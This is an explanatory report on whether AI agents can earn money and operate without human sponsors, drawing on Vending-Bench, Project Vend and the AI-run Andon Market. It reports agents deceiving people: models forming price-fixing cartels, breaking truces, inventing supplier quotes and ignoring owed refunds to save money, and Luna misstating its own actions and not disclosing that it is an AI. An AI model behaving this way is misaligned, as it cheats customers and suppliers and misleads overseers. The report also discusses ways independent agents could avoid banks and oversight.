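Costs may rise less steeply in practice. An agent that gets through the early part of a job may have understood it and become less likely to fail, and agents in the Remote Labor Index did about as well on long projects as on short ones. Spending more on each attempt doesn't always help. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* compares two settings of the same model in a business simulation. At maximum effort, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort but earned less. The company suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and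 forgot more.

### A year with a vending machine

That simulation is the best-known test of whether an AI agent can run a business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, first released it as Vending-Bench. According to Steel.dev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs on that version, but every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then get stuck in what Steel.dev calls "meltdown" loops. These failures didn't seem to be caused by running out of working memory.

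Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent gets $500, one vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storage room to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

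Andon Labs made this version harder after running real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or try to trick the agent. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent works mostly through tools that Andon Labs provides, so the benchmark tests business sense and persistence more than the ability to use a screen.

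The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since beaten it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results for three more models on 24 September, with six runs each.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
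| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two scores. But scores have clearly risen overall. When Futurism reported on the test in early 2026, Opus 4.6 was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which had a balance of just under $5,500. GPT-6 Astra has since made almost twice as much as Opus 4.6. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep working at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or looking for better suppliers.

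Agents still seem to miss most of the available profit. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra ended with about a quarter of that. Because the $63,000 is an estimate, it is weaker evidence than a measured human score, such as the students' score on OSWorld. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, the rate Andon Labs calculates from past results, it would take almost five years to reach $63,000.

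However, a self-funding agent only has to cover its costs, not match a skilled person. GPT-6 Astra made about $15,000 on top of its starting money. Andon Labs says a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. At an illustrative price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost $1,500 to $2,500, and the text the model reads would add to that. The best models would probably still make a profit.

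Running a real machine would also mean paying someone to bring the drinks to it. At $20 an hour for five hours a week, that would cost $5,200 a year. Adding $2,000 for tokens would bring the total to $7,200, which is nearly all of the $7,500 that Opus 4.6 made, but only about half of GPT-6 Astra's profit.

### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

Some agents behaved in ways that could get a real business into trouble. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

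According to Inc. Russia, Sol started the first price-fixing agreement by persuading the others not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15. It then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus also cut its price to $2.14, Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

Opus proposed or joined such agreements in all six runs. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also invented cheaper offers from other suppliers to push prices down. It began selling wholesale to its competitors and threatened a price war if they refused to charge the retail prices it wanted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed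 similar arrangements.

Opus never lied directly to its customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed them. It paid $8.54 in refunds across the six runs, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. The agents could complain to management, but management always sent the same automatic reply and took no action.

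Opus set its record of $11,182 in the solo version of the test, where there are no competing agents to make or break truces with, although TechRepublic attributes the record to this conduct. TechFeed reports that Opus came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400.

Refusing refunds probably added little to Opus's profits. If Opus owed about as much in refunds as Sol paid, it saved roughly $650 over six runs, or $108 per run, less than 2% of its final balance. The invented supplier offers may have been worth more, because they lowered the cost of everything it sold.

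Other models have behaved in similar ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote. Opus 4.8 had mostly avoided such tactics but earned less. The three models Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

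The results don't show that dishonesty increases profit. Sol won in July while paying far more in refunds than Opus, and Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers but made less money than Opus 5. In a real market, dishonesty would also have costs that the test leaves out. Cheated suppliers might stop selling to the agent, customers could get their money back through their card company, and a regulator could impose a fine. With these costs, a business that looked profitable in the simulation might lose money.

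According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs acknowledges that the models knew they were in a simulation, and regards the results more as observations than as a reliable ranking of the models' honesty. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, still doesn't think people should dismiss the results. People generally know the difference between a game and real life, but he says nobody has shown that current models do.

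### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the workplace messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, which Claudius didn't know.

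Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two that sold a Dutch chocolate milk. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a business. Some of its mistakes were:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out.
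- For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.
- It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, and Claudius agreed to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The worst loss came from cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. One employee asked for one as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It bought many and sold them for less than it had paid.

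On 31 March, Claudius also imagined a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after deciding the episode had been an April Fool's joke, though nobody had planned one. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused this.

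Anthropic blamed many of the business mistakes on poor tools and on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant customers' requests. That training suits an agent that works for a sponsor but loses money for one that must fund itself from its profits.

Andon Labs saw the same weakness elsewhere. By August 2025 it had put seven machines in the offices of several companies, run by agents using six different models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales but says no agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. One agent ran a sale in which customers could buy $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with the credit he had just received. In the same sale, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It cancelled orders from the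 sale after asking Andon Labs for advice.

The shop in Anthropic's office later did much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also ask customers to pay before it ordered anything. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Money-losing weeks became rare.

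One of the simplest and most useful changes Anthropic made was to tell Claudius to check the cost and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic. A second agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, also made a decent profit on many of its products.

Giving Claudius a manager was less successful. Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, and it cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they had many of the same blind spots.

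Claudius remained easy to exploit. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee explained that a 1958 American law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

In both phases, people did work that an agent without a sponsor would have to pay for. Staff delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and sorted out problems with customers. In the second phase, Claudius also had to ask a person before every purchase. If this help took five hours a week at $20 an hour, the shop would have to make another $100 a week to pay for it, on top of the cost of running the model.

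Project Vend is good evidence that agents' business skills can improve quickly, since the losses mostly disappeared within a year. But better models, better tools and stricter procedures all arrived during that year, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of trying to trick Claudius, which would have made its later months easier.

### One profitable niche

An agent that fails at most freelance projects could still cover its costs by serving one niche cheaply and reliably. Qu and colleagues cite a report by a writer named Benavides about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 from them in a week.

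That comes to about 10 cents per post, so the agent would profit only if each post cost less than that to produce. Qu and colleagues mention a cost of a dollar an hour for a cheap model. Running it nonstop for a week would cost $168 and leave $32. With a more expensive model, the agent would probably write better posts but lose money.

Specialising also helps an agent's reputation. An agent that sold only logos and satisfied most of its clients would avoid the bad reviews that ruin a generalist freelancer.

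But a niche that an agent can serve alone is also open to a person who uses the same model. Suppose an attempt at a logo costs $10, and clients accept half of the agent's logos. The agent has to charge at least $20 to break even. A designer who spends $5 worth of her time checking and correcting each one might raise the acceptance rate to 90%. She can then charge as little as

($10 + $5) / 0.9 ≈ $16.67

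and still get paid for her time. At any price between $16.67 and $20, she makes money and the unsupervised agent doesn't. The agent has the advantage only where checking adds little to quality, or where attempts are so cheap that failures hardly matter, as they may be for blog posts.

Fraud is an exception, because a criminal's agent doesn't need satisfied customers. It can abandon an account with a bad reputation and open another. Business email fraud, an example METR gives, is therefore a more worrying source of income than freelance work, although the agent would have to find victims and get past banks and police.

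Qu and colleagues expect profitable niches to decay as platforms change their rules and competitors copy whatever works, and they think a fully independent agent would have to keep finding new ones. The blog-writing agent's profit of $32 a week would disappear if its income fell by 16%.

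## Whether an agent can buy, hire and own without a human sponsor

An agent that earns more than it costs to run still needs somewhere to keep the money. The blog-writing agent's $200 came through publishing platforms, which pay whoever holds the account. If the account holder is a human sponsor, the money belongs to the sponsor and not the agent.

In the threshold argument, an agent rents servers, signs contracts and hires people much as a human bookkeeper could. It may be able to fill in every form, but many require the applicant's legal identity, and the law doesn't recognise software as a legal person. Xu (2026) says in *The Agent Economy* that today's agents can't own assets, make binding agreements or receive payments directly, because a person always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Xu thinks blockchains can end this dependence, but they do so for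 only some of the things an economic actor needs.

| What an economic actor needs | What an agent can do now | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Apply for a business bank account and run it, or create a cryptocurrency wallet | The bank's customer is a person or company, but a wallet needs neither |
| A verified identity | Use a key to show that all its messages come from the same source | Official documents name a person |
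| The power to contract | Negotiate and accept terms | The contract binds the person or company the agent acts for |
| A way to employ people | Advertise, interview, choose staff, give instructions | The employer is a person or company with legal duties |
| Property that others respect | Stop others from spending its coins | Only a person or company can sue to get property back |

### Accounts and identity

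Banks have to check who their customers are, and for a company this usually means checking the people who own or run it. An agent has no passport or social security number. Xu adds that putting the agent inside a shell company or a trust doesn't solve this, because both still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

An agent can do most of the other work. In April 2026 the American financial company Meow launched a service that lets agents open business accounts, issue company cards, send money and manage invoices, according to its announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026). According to FF News, the agents open and manage accounts on behalf of users, so if the small firm's agent opened one, the money in it would belong to the firm.

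Opening a cryptocurrency wallet requires no application. The agent's program generates a private key for signing payments and a matching public key that lets others check the signatures. Xu suggests that an agent could also use its keys as an identity. It would build a public record of completed jobs and offer that reputation as security for a loan, since it would lose the reputation if it didn't repay.

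With this, a client could confirm that the agent bidding for a job is the one that did the last fifty. The client still wouldn't know whom to sue, and an agent with a ruined reputation could generate new keys for free. A reputation is therefore security only for a loan smaller than the income the agent would lose by starting again. If a good record brought in an extra $32 a week and took 20 weeks to rebuild, it would be worth about $640, and a careful lender wouldn't lend more than that.

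### Paying under a mandate and paying by key

Qu and colleagues mention two new payment systems, AP2 and x402, as signs that machines could soon pay for things without human involvement. The systems solve different problems, and only one assumes a person is behind the agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised. Suppose the small firm needs printer paper. If the owner is at her desk, the agent fills a basket and she signs a mandate for those items at that price. If she is going away, she can sign one in advance that allows the agent to spend up to £60 on paper that week. The shop then has evidence that a person authorised the purchase, and if the agent buys £600 of paper instead, anyone who checks the mandate can see that it exceeded its instructions.

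The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402. Its name comes from 402, a code meaning "Payment Required" that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and that websites hardly ever used. A payment works like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a company's financial data.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar), and repeats its request with the payment attached.
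4. The server, or a company that handles payments for it, checks the signature, collects the money and sends the data.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the basic exchange doesn't require identifying the wallet's owner. The system also suits very small purchases. Xu notes that card processors charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, so the fee on a payment of a tenth of a cent for one use of a model would be about 300 times the price.

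An agent spending under a mandate uses someone else's money, and that person can withdraw permission. An agent that holds funds by key alone needs no permission as long as nobody else has the key. If the developer keeps a copy, they can empty the wallet at any time, and the agent is no more independent than the firm's invoice agent. Both kinds of agent can pay through x402, so using it is little evidence of who controls the money.

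Even an agent with the only copy of its wallet key depends on other people. Qu and colleagues say that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, but the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze coins held at a particular address, and any seller can refuse to deal with the agent. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price moves so much that an agent saving for next month's server bill might end up without enough to pay it.

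It is becoming easier for agents to buy from ordinary shops. Valliani (2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and Stripe released payment systems for agents within months of one another, though the report was written for the Solana blockchain, which stands to gain from such payments. The cryptocurrency company MoonPay has a card that lets an agent spend stablecoins at shops that accept Mastercard. The card makes a stablecoin wallet much more useful, but the company that issues the card can cancel it.

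### Contracts and property

Software has made contracts for decades. An online shop can accept an order without a person reviewing it, and American law generally treats the contract as binding on the business that uses the software. An agent can therefore make contracts for a sponsor but not for itself. If the invoice agent orders paper and the firm doesn't pay, the supplier can sue the firm. If an agent without a sponsor orders paper and doesn't pay, the supplier has nobody to sue, so a sensible supplier will want payment in advance.

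An agent that pays first for a box of paper takes on the risk, because it can't sue if the box never arrives. Xu proposes a smart contract that holds the payment until the seller proves it has done the work. This could work well when one agent hires another to run a calculation, because a program can check the result. It works badly for paper, because the program can't check whether the box arrived or whether the paper was wet. Somebody has to inspect the delivery and report back, and both sides have to trust that report.

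A key keeps other people from spending an agent's coins, much as a lock keeps them out of a house. If a burglar breaks the lock, the homeowner can go to the police and the courts, which will treat the house as hers. An agent without a sponsor has no such legal recourse if someone takes its coins.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, has tested most of these points with a small shop in San Francisco. It opened Andon Market in the Cow Hollow district on 10 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge.

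The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that they put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that people also helped with permits and other legal matters, which Petersson said Luna sometimes struggled with. Luna thus had human help in getting its premises, bank account and legal permission to trade.

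The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always say it was an AI unless someone asked, because it thought saying so would confuse candidates and put off good ones. A local artist negotiated with Luna over which of her works the shop would display and on what terms, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*.

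Luna chose the staff, but Andon Labs employs them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the company's assurance that no worker's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, which the company qualified with "For now." Luna paid the one man it hired $24 an hour and the two women $22, and said he had more experience. If the women disputed that, their claim would be against Andon Labs, as their employer.

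Accounts differ on whether people approve what Luna buys. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes difficult ones to "the Board". It gives orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards as examples of what Luna approved itself. But a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still have to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions.

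Luna's own word isn't worth much here. Press reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collected in *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* say it made false claims about its own actions, including about signing leases and ordering products. Its mistakes are better evidence that nobody was checking every order:

- Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale in the shop.
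- It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on Yelp.
- It lost the staff rota the day after opening, and scheduling mistakes in the first weeks closed the shop for three days.
- It kept buying candles.
- It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the mural and the merchandise came out slightly different each time.

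In June two doctors tried to buy a pair of mugs, but Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take their money. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

An employee told IEEE Spectrum, "I'm running the store, and then there's an AI that has a checklist." He doesn't always follow Luna's instructions. He may skip an errand that would take him to the back of the shop so that somebody is still watching the front.

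Most of these are failures of memory and attention, which better models may well fix, but even a better model couldn't be the tenant or the employer.

### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which the company believes no AI boss had done before. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's own handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could lead to dismissal.

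Luna had given the employee informal warnings and extra training for months, but it had lost track of the handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and to think about whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had advised dismissing the employee in a conversation.

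There were other reasons to dismiss the employee, including a trip to buy snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Luna was then too quick to find a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

When Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. Luna therefore had less trouble judging the case than noticing that there was a decision to make, which its owners had to point out.

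Petersson told Fortune, according to Lichtenberg, that agents now run real businesses without a single human decision-maker, including a café in Sweden that passed a labour inspection. That may describe an ordinary day, but it doesn't fit the lease, the permits or this dismissal. Andon Labs calls safety from human oversight "a mirage" on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, but the staff in its own shop rely on human oversight for protection.

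### Whether the shop makes money

On 22 April, less than two weeks after the opening, Backlund said Luna was making a profit. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes the remark but gives no figures. The same week, the New York Times article reported that the shop had lost $13,000.

Later reports support the Times. The Next Web wrote in August that the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and SFGate reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Backlund may have meant that the shop sold goods for more than it paid for them, but the shop as a whole has lost money.

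The size of the loss is less clear. A fall of $40,000 in five months averages $8,000 a month, though some of that money paid for stock and fittings that the shop still has. The store lead told Axios that backers would cover the rent and operations for three years. If the rent doesn't come out of Luna's budget, adding five months of it at $7,500 a month would bring the total shortfall to about $77,500.

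Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Rent is about $250 a day, and one employee at $24 an hour for eight hours costs $192, which leaves about $58 for everything else. If the $500 refers to sales, the estimate is much too low. If goods cost the shop half their sale price, it would need about $884 in sales a day to cover only the rent and that employee.

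Luna predicted that it would turn a profit within three months. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders said this was unlikely, but that better models might make the store profitable during its three-year lease. They planned to switch models as new ones came out, which may explain why early reports list Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star's August article lists it as Claude Opus 4.8. For now, Luna needs a sponsor to provide money as well as to sign documents.

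### Hiring strangers by the task

An agent can have somebody collect a parcel without becoming an employer. On RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, people list their skills and location, and agents find them through a programming interface and give them tasks. Workers get paid in stablecoins when they finish, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it.

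Semafor, citing WIRED, reported that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements by 18 February. The jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. At least one job met a practical need, when an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

An advertisement doesn't always lead to paid work. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him, so he began to apply for jobs. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened:

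- He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and never heard back.
- An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him as well.
- He accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting place while he was in the taxi, and when he got there, the flyers weren't ready.

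One reporter earned nothing in two days on the site and found that every task was advertising for AI start-ups. His experience is thin evidence about a whole market, but if it was typical, many of the agents on the site were working for corporate sponsors that wanted publicity.

The site shows that an agent with a wallet can pay for a physical errand without signing an employment contract. This works because the errand is short and the worker risks little by doing it before getting paid. Regular employees like those at Andon Market need somebody to handle their taxes and pay them if they get hurt. A person who slipped while putting up flyers for an agent without a sponsor would have nobody to claim compensation from.

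### The case for limited legal personality

One way to fill that gap would be to let the agent itself be sued. The law already treats companies as legal persons for practical reasons, and Qu and colleagues discuss doing something similar for agents. A court could then fine an agent or order it to stop doing something, and the law could require it to carry insurance or put up a bond, which is money set aside in advance to pay for harm. This would not give the agent the rights of a human being.

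Courts currently look for a responsible person or company. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues think this approach will be harder to apply to an agent that has spent years changing its strategies and starting copies of itself. Its behaviour may no longer resemble what the developer built, and the developer may no longer exist. Someone who loses money to such an agent can recover it only if there is still a defendant who can pay.

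The main objection is that people could use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose a developer gives an agent $5,000 and withdraws its profits every week, and the agent then causes $200,000 of harm. If only the agent is liable, the victims can recover at most $5,000. A compulsory bond of $100,000 would raise this to $105,000, still leaving them $95,000 short.

Qu and colleagues therefore favour a compromise. Courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, but anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it would remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. In the example, the developer would owe the missing $95,000. This seems much better than making the agent solely liable, because it doesn't reward the developer for underfunding the agent.

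But a court can seize funds only if somebody can hand them over or freeze them. That is possible for money in a bank and for most stablecoins, but not for bitcoin when the agent has the only key, and that kind of independence is why the proposal is needed. Registration has a similar weakness. Agents with honest owners would probably register and pay for a bond, but an agent that made its money from fraud wouldn't register unless banks and cloud companies refused to serve unregistered agents.

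Legal personality could also give agents more independence. A registered agent could hold a bank account, sign a lease and sue a supplier in its own name, without a sponsor. Andy Ayrey, whose non-profit holds Truth Terminal's wallets until AI systems can own property, would presumably welcome this. But an insurer might take over part of the sponsor's role, because an agent that had to be insured would lose its right to trade if the insurer cancelled the policy.

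### Barrier or formality

Sponsoring an agent can take very little work. Someone might sign for an account once and then ignore the agent for a year. Companies are making this easier. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with email, a phone, a browser and banking. So far it is a research preview with a waiting list.

The signature still matters because whoever signs is responsible for the agent and can close the account. It matters more when the agent is likely to do more harm. If there is a 1% chance each year that the agent causes a claim of $50,000, a sponsor who understands the risk would want at least $500 a year. At a 10% chance, the sponsor would want at least $5,000. The blog-writing agent makes a profit of $32 a week, or $1,664 a year, so it could afford the first sponsor but not the second. The need for a sponsor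 therefore works a little like compulsory insurance, since more dangerous agents have to pay more.

This fails when sponsors are careless or have nothing to lose. A person without savings may not worry about a claim for $50,000, because he couldn't pay it. But an agent that relied on such a person would be taking a risk too. He would legally own the account, so he could keep the money, and the agent couldn't sue him.

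An agent that stays online can avoid much of this. It can keep stablecoins in its own wallet, use them to buy model access and rent a server from providers that accept them, and sell its work to customers who don't ask who it is. None of these steps necessarily requires a person's signature. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by banks, platforms and governments affects how common independent agents will be, but doesn't determine whether they can exist.

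Some agents could probably operate without a human sponsor, but how common they are and how much they can earn matter a great deal. An agent that can't use a bank, rent a shop or employ staff has to compete for the customers it can still serve. Many clients won't send cryptocurrency to an unknown supplier they could never sue, so the agent will have to spend more on finding work or charge less for it. This could make an agent that would otherwise just break even lose money.

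New payment systems could make it harder, as well as easier, for agents to act independently. When few agents carried a mandate, meaning proof of who had authorised them, a shop that required one would have turned nearly all agents away. If mandates become common, shops can refuse agents without one and lose few sales. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, adding costs for fully automated customers, and checking for a human in sensitive transactions. None of these measures would stop every agent, since identity checks sometimes fail to stop human fraudsters too.

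Needing a sponsor is therefore a substantial barrier to running a shop like Andon Market, but a fairly weak one to selling text or code for cryptocurrency. Better computer use does little to change this, because an agent that can fill in a lease perfectly still needs a sponsor's name on it.

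## How far copying multiplies what one agent can do

An agent with its own wallet and no sponsor might do as much as one person who works online and avoids banks. But software, unlike a person, can be copied with all its skills, and a thousand copies of the agent would matter far more than one.

This is possible because developers train a model once and can then run it many times. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can load it onto as many chips as they can afford. One loaded model can also work on many tasks at once, so two invoice agents may share a model and differ only in their instructions, notes and passwords. An agent that rents its model from a company could therefore start a copy of itself without having the weights, but the company could cut off both at the same time.

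### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies rests on two numbers, which he gives in a footnote to his Cold Takes post. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

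or 300 million copies for a year each. He adapted both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power AI will need by comparing it with biological brains. He also assumes that the system arrives around 2036. His total is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the computers trained the system in only four months, they could run about 900 million copies at a time.

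Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ calculations for each second of human work looks reasonable today. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. These figures imply between 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second of human work, a range that includes Karnofsky's figure.

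His training run would take much more computation than any company could do today. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computers OpenAI used for running its models could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ calculations would take about 270 years. OpenAI has bought more chips since then, and training may use chips more efficiently than running models does, but computers with ten times the output would still need about 27 years.

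Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training. If a current model took 10²⁷ calculations to train, the same computing power could run about 300,000 copies for a year, assuming each copy needs as much as Karnofsky estimated. So if human-level computer use first appears in a model trained at roughly that scale, the initial number of copies could be a thousandth of his estimate. That number could still grow quickly, because a large AI company has more computers than it uses for one training run.

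Epoch AI also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and compared this with the number needed to match eight hours of a person's work. Estimating that number from the speed of human thought gave 80 million workers, while estimating it from the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks gave 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

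That interval is so wide that its top end matches Karnofsky's number. The estimate also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current AI can't, however much computing power it has, so 7 million copies couldn't replace 7 million employees.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. The prediction assumes large improvements in efficiency, so it doesn't independently confirm Karnofsky's estimate.

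Far fewer copies could matter if they all worked in one field. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post, points out that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers drive AI progress. Even 300,000 human-level copies would greatly outnumber them.

### The copies that companies run now

In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than 35 million people a week used Codex and ChatGPT Work, its tools for delegating work to agents, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. OpenAI also launched Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers. The weekly user figure doesn't measure how many agents run at once, since one person might run an agent for ten minutes a week while another runs several all day.

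The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published more direct measures of the amount of work. According to Inc. Russia's report on AISI's 30 November letter to the prime minister, each OpenAI researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. In September, the agents' work would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If both figures describe the same period, a day of agent work at those prices costs about a third of a researcher's daily pay.

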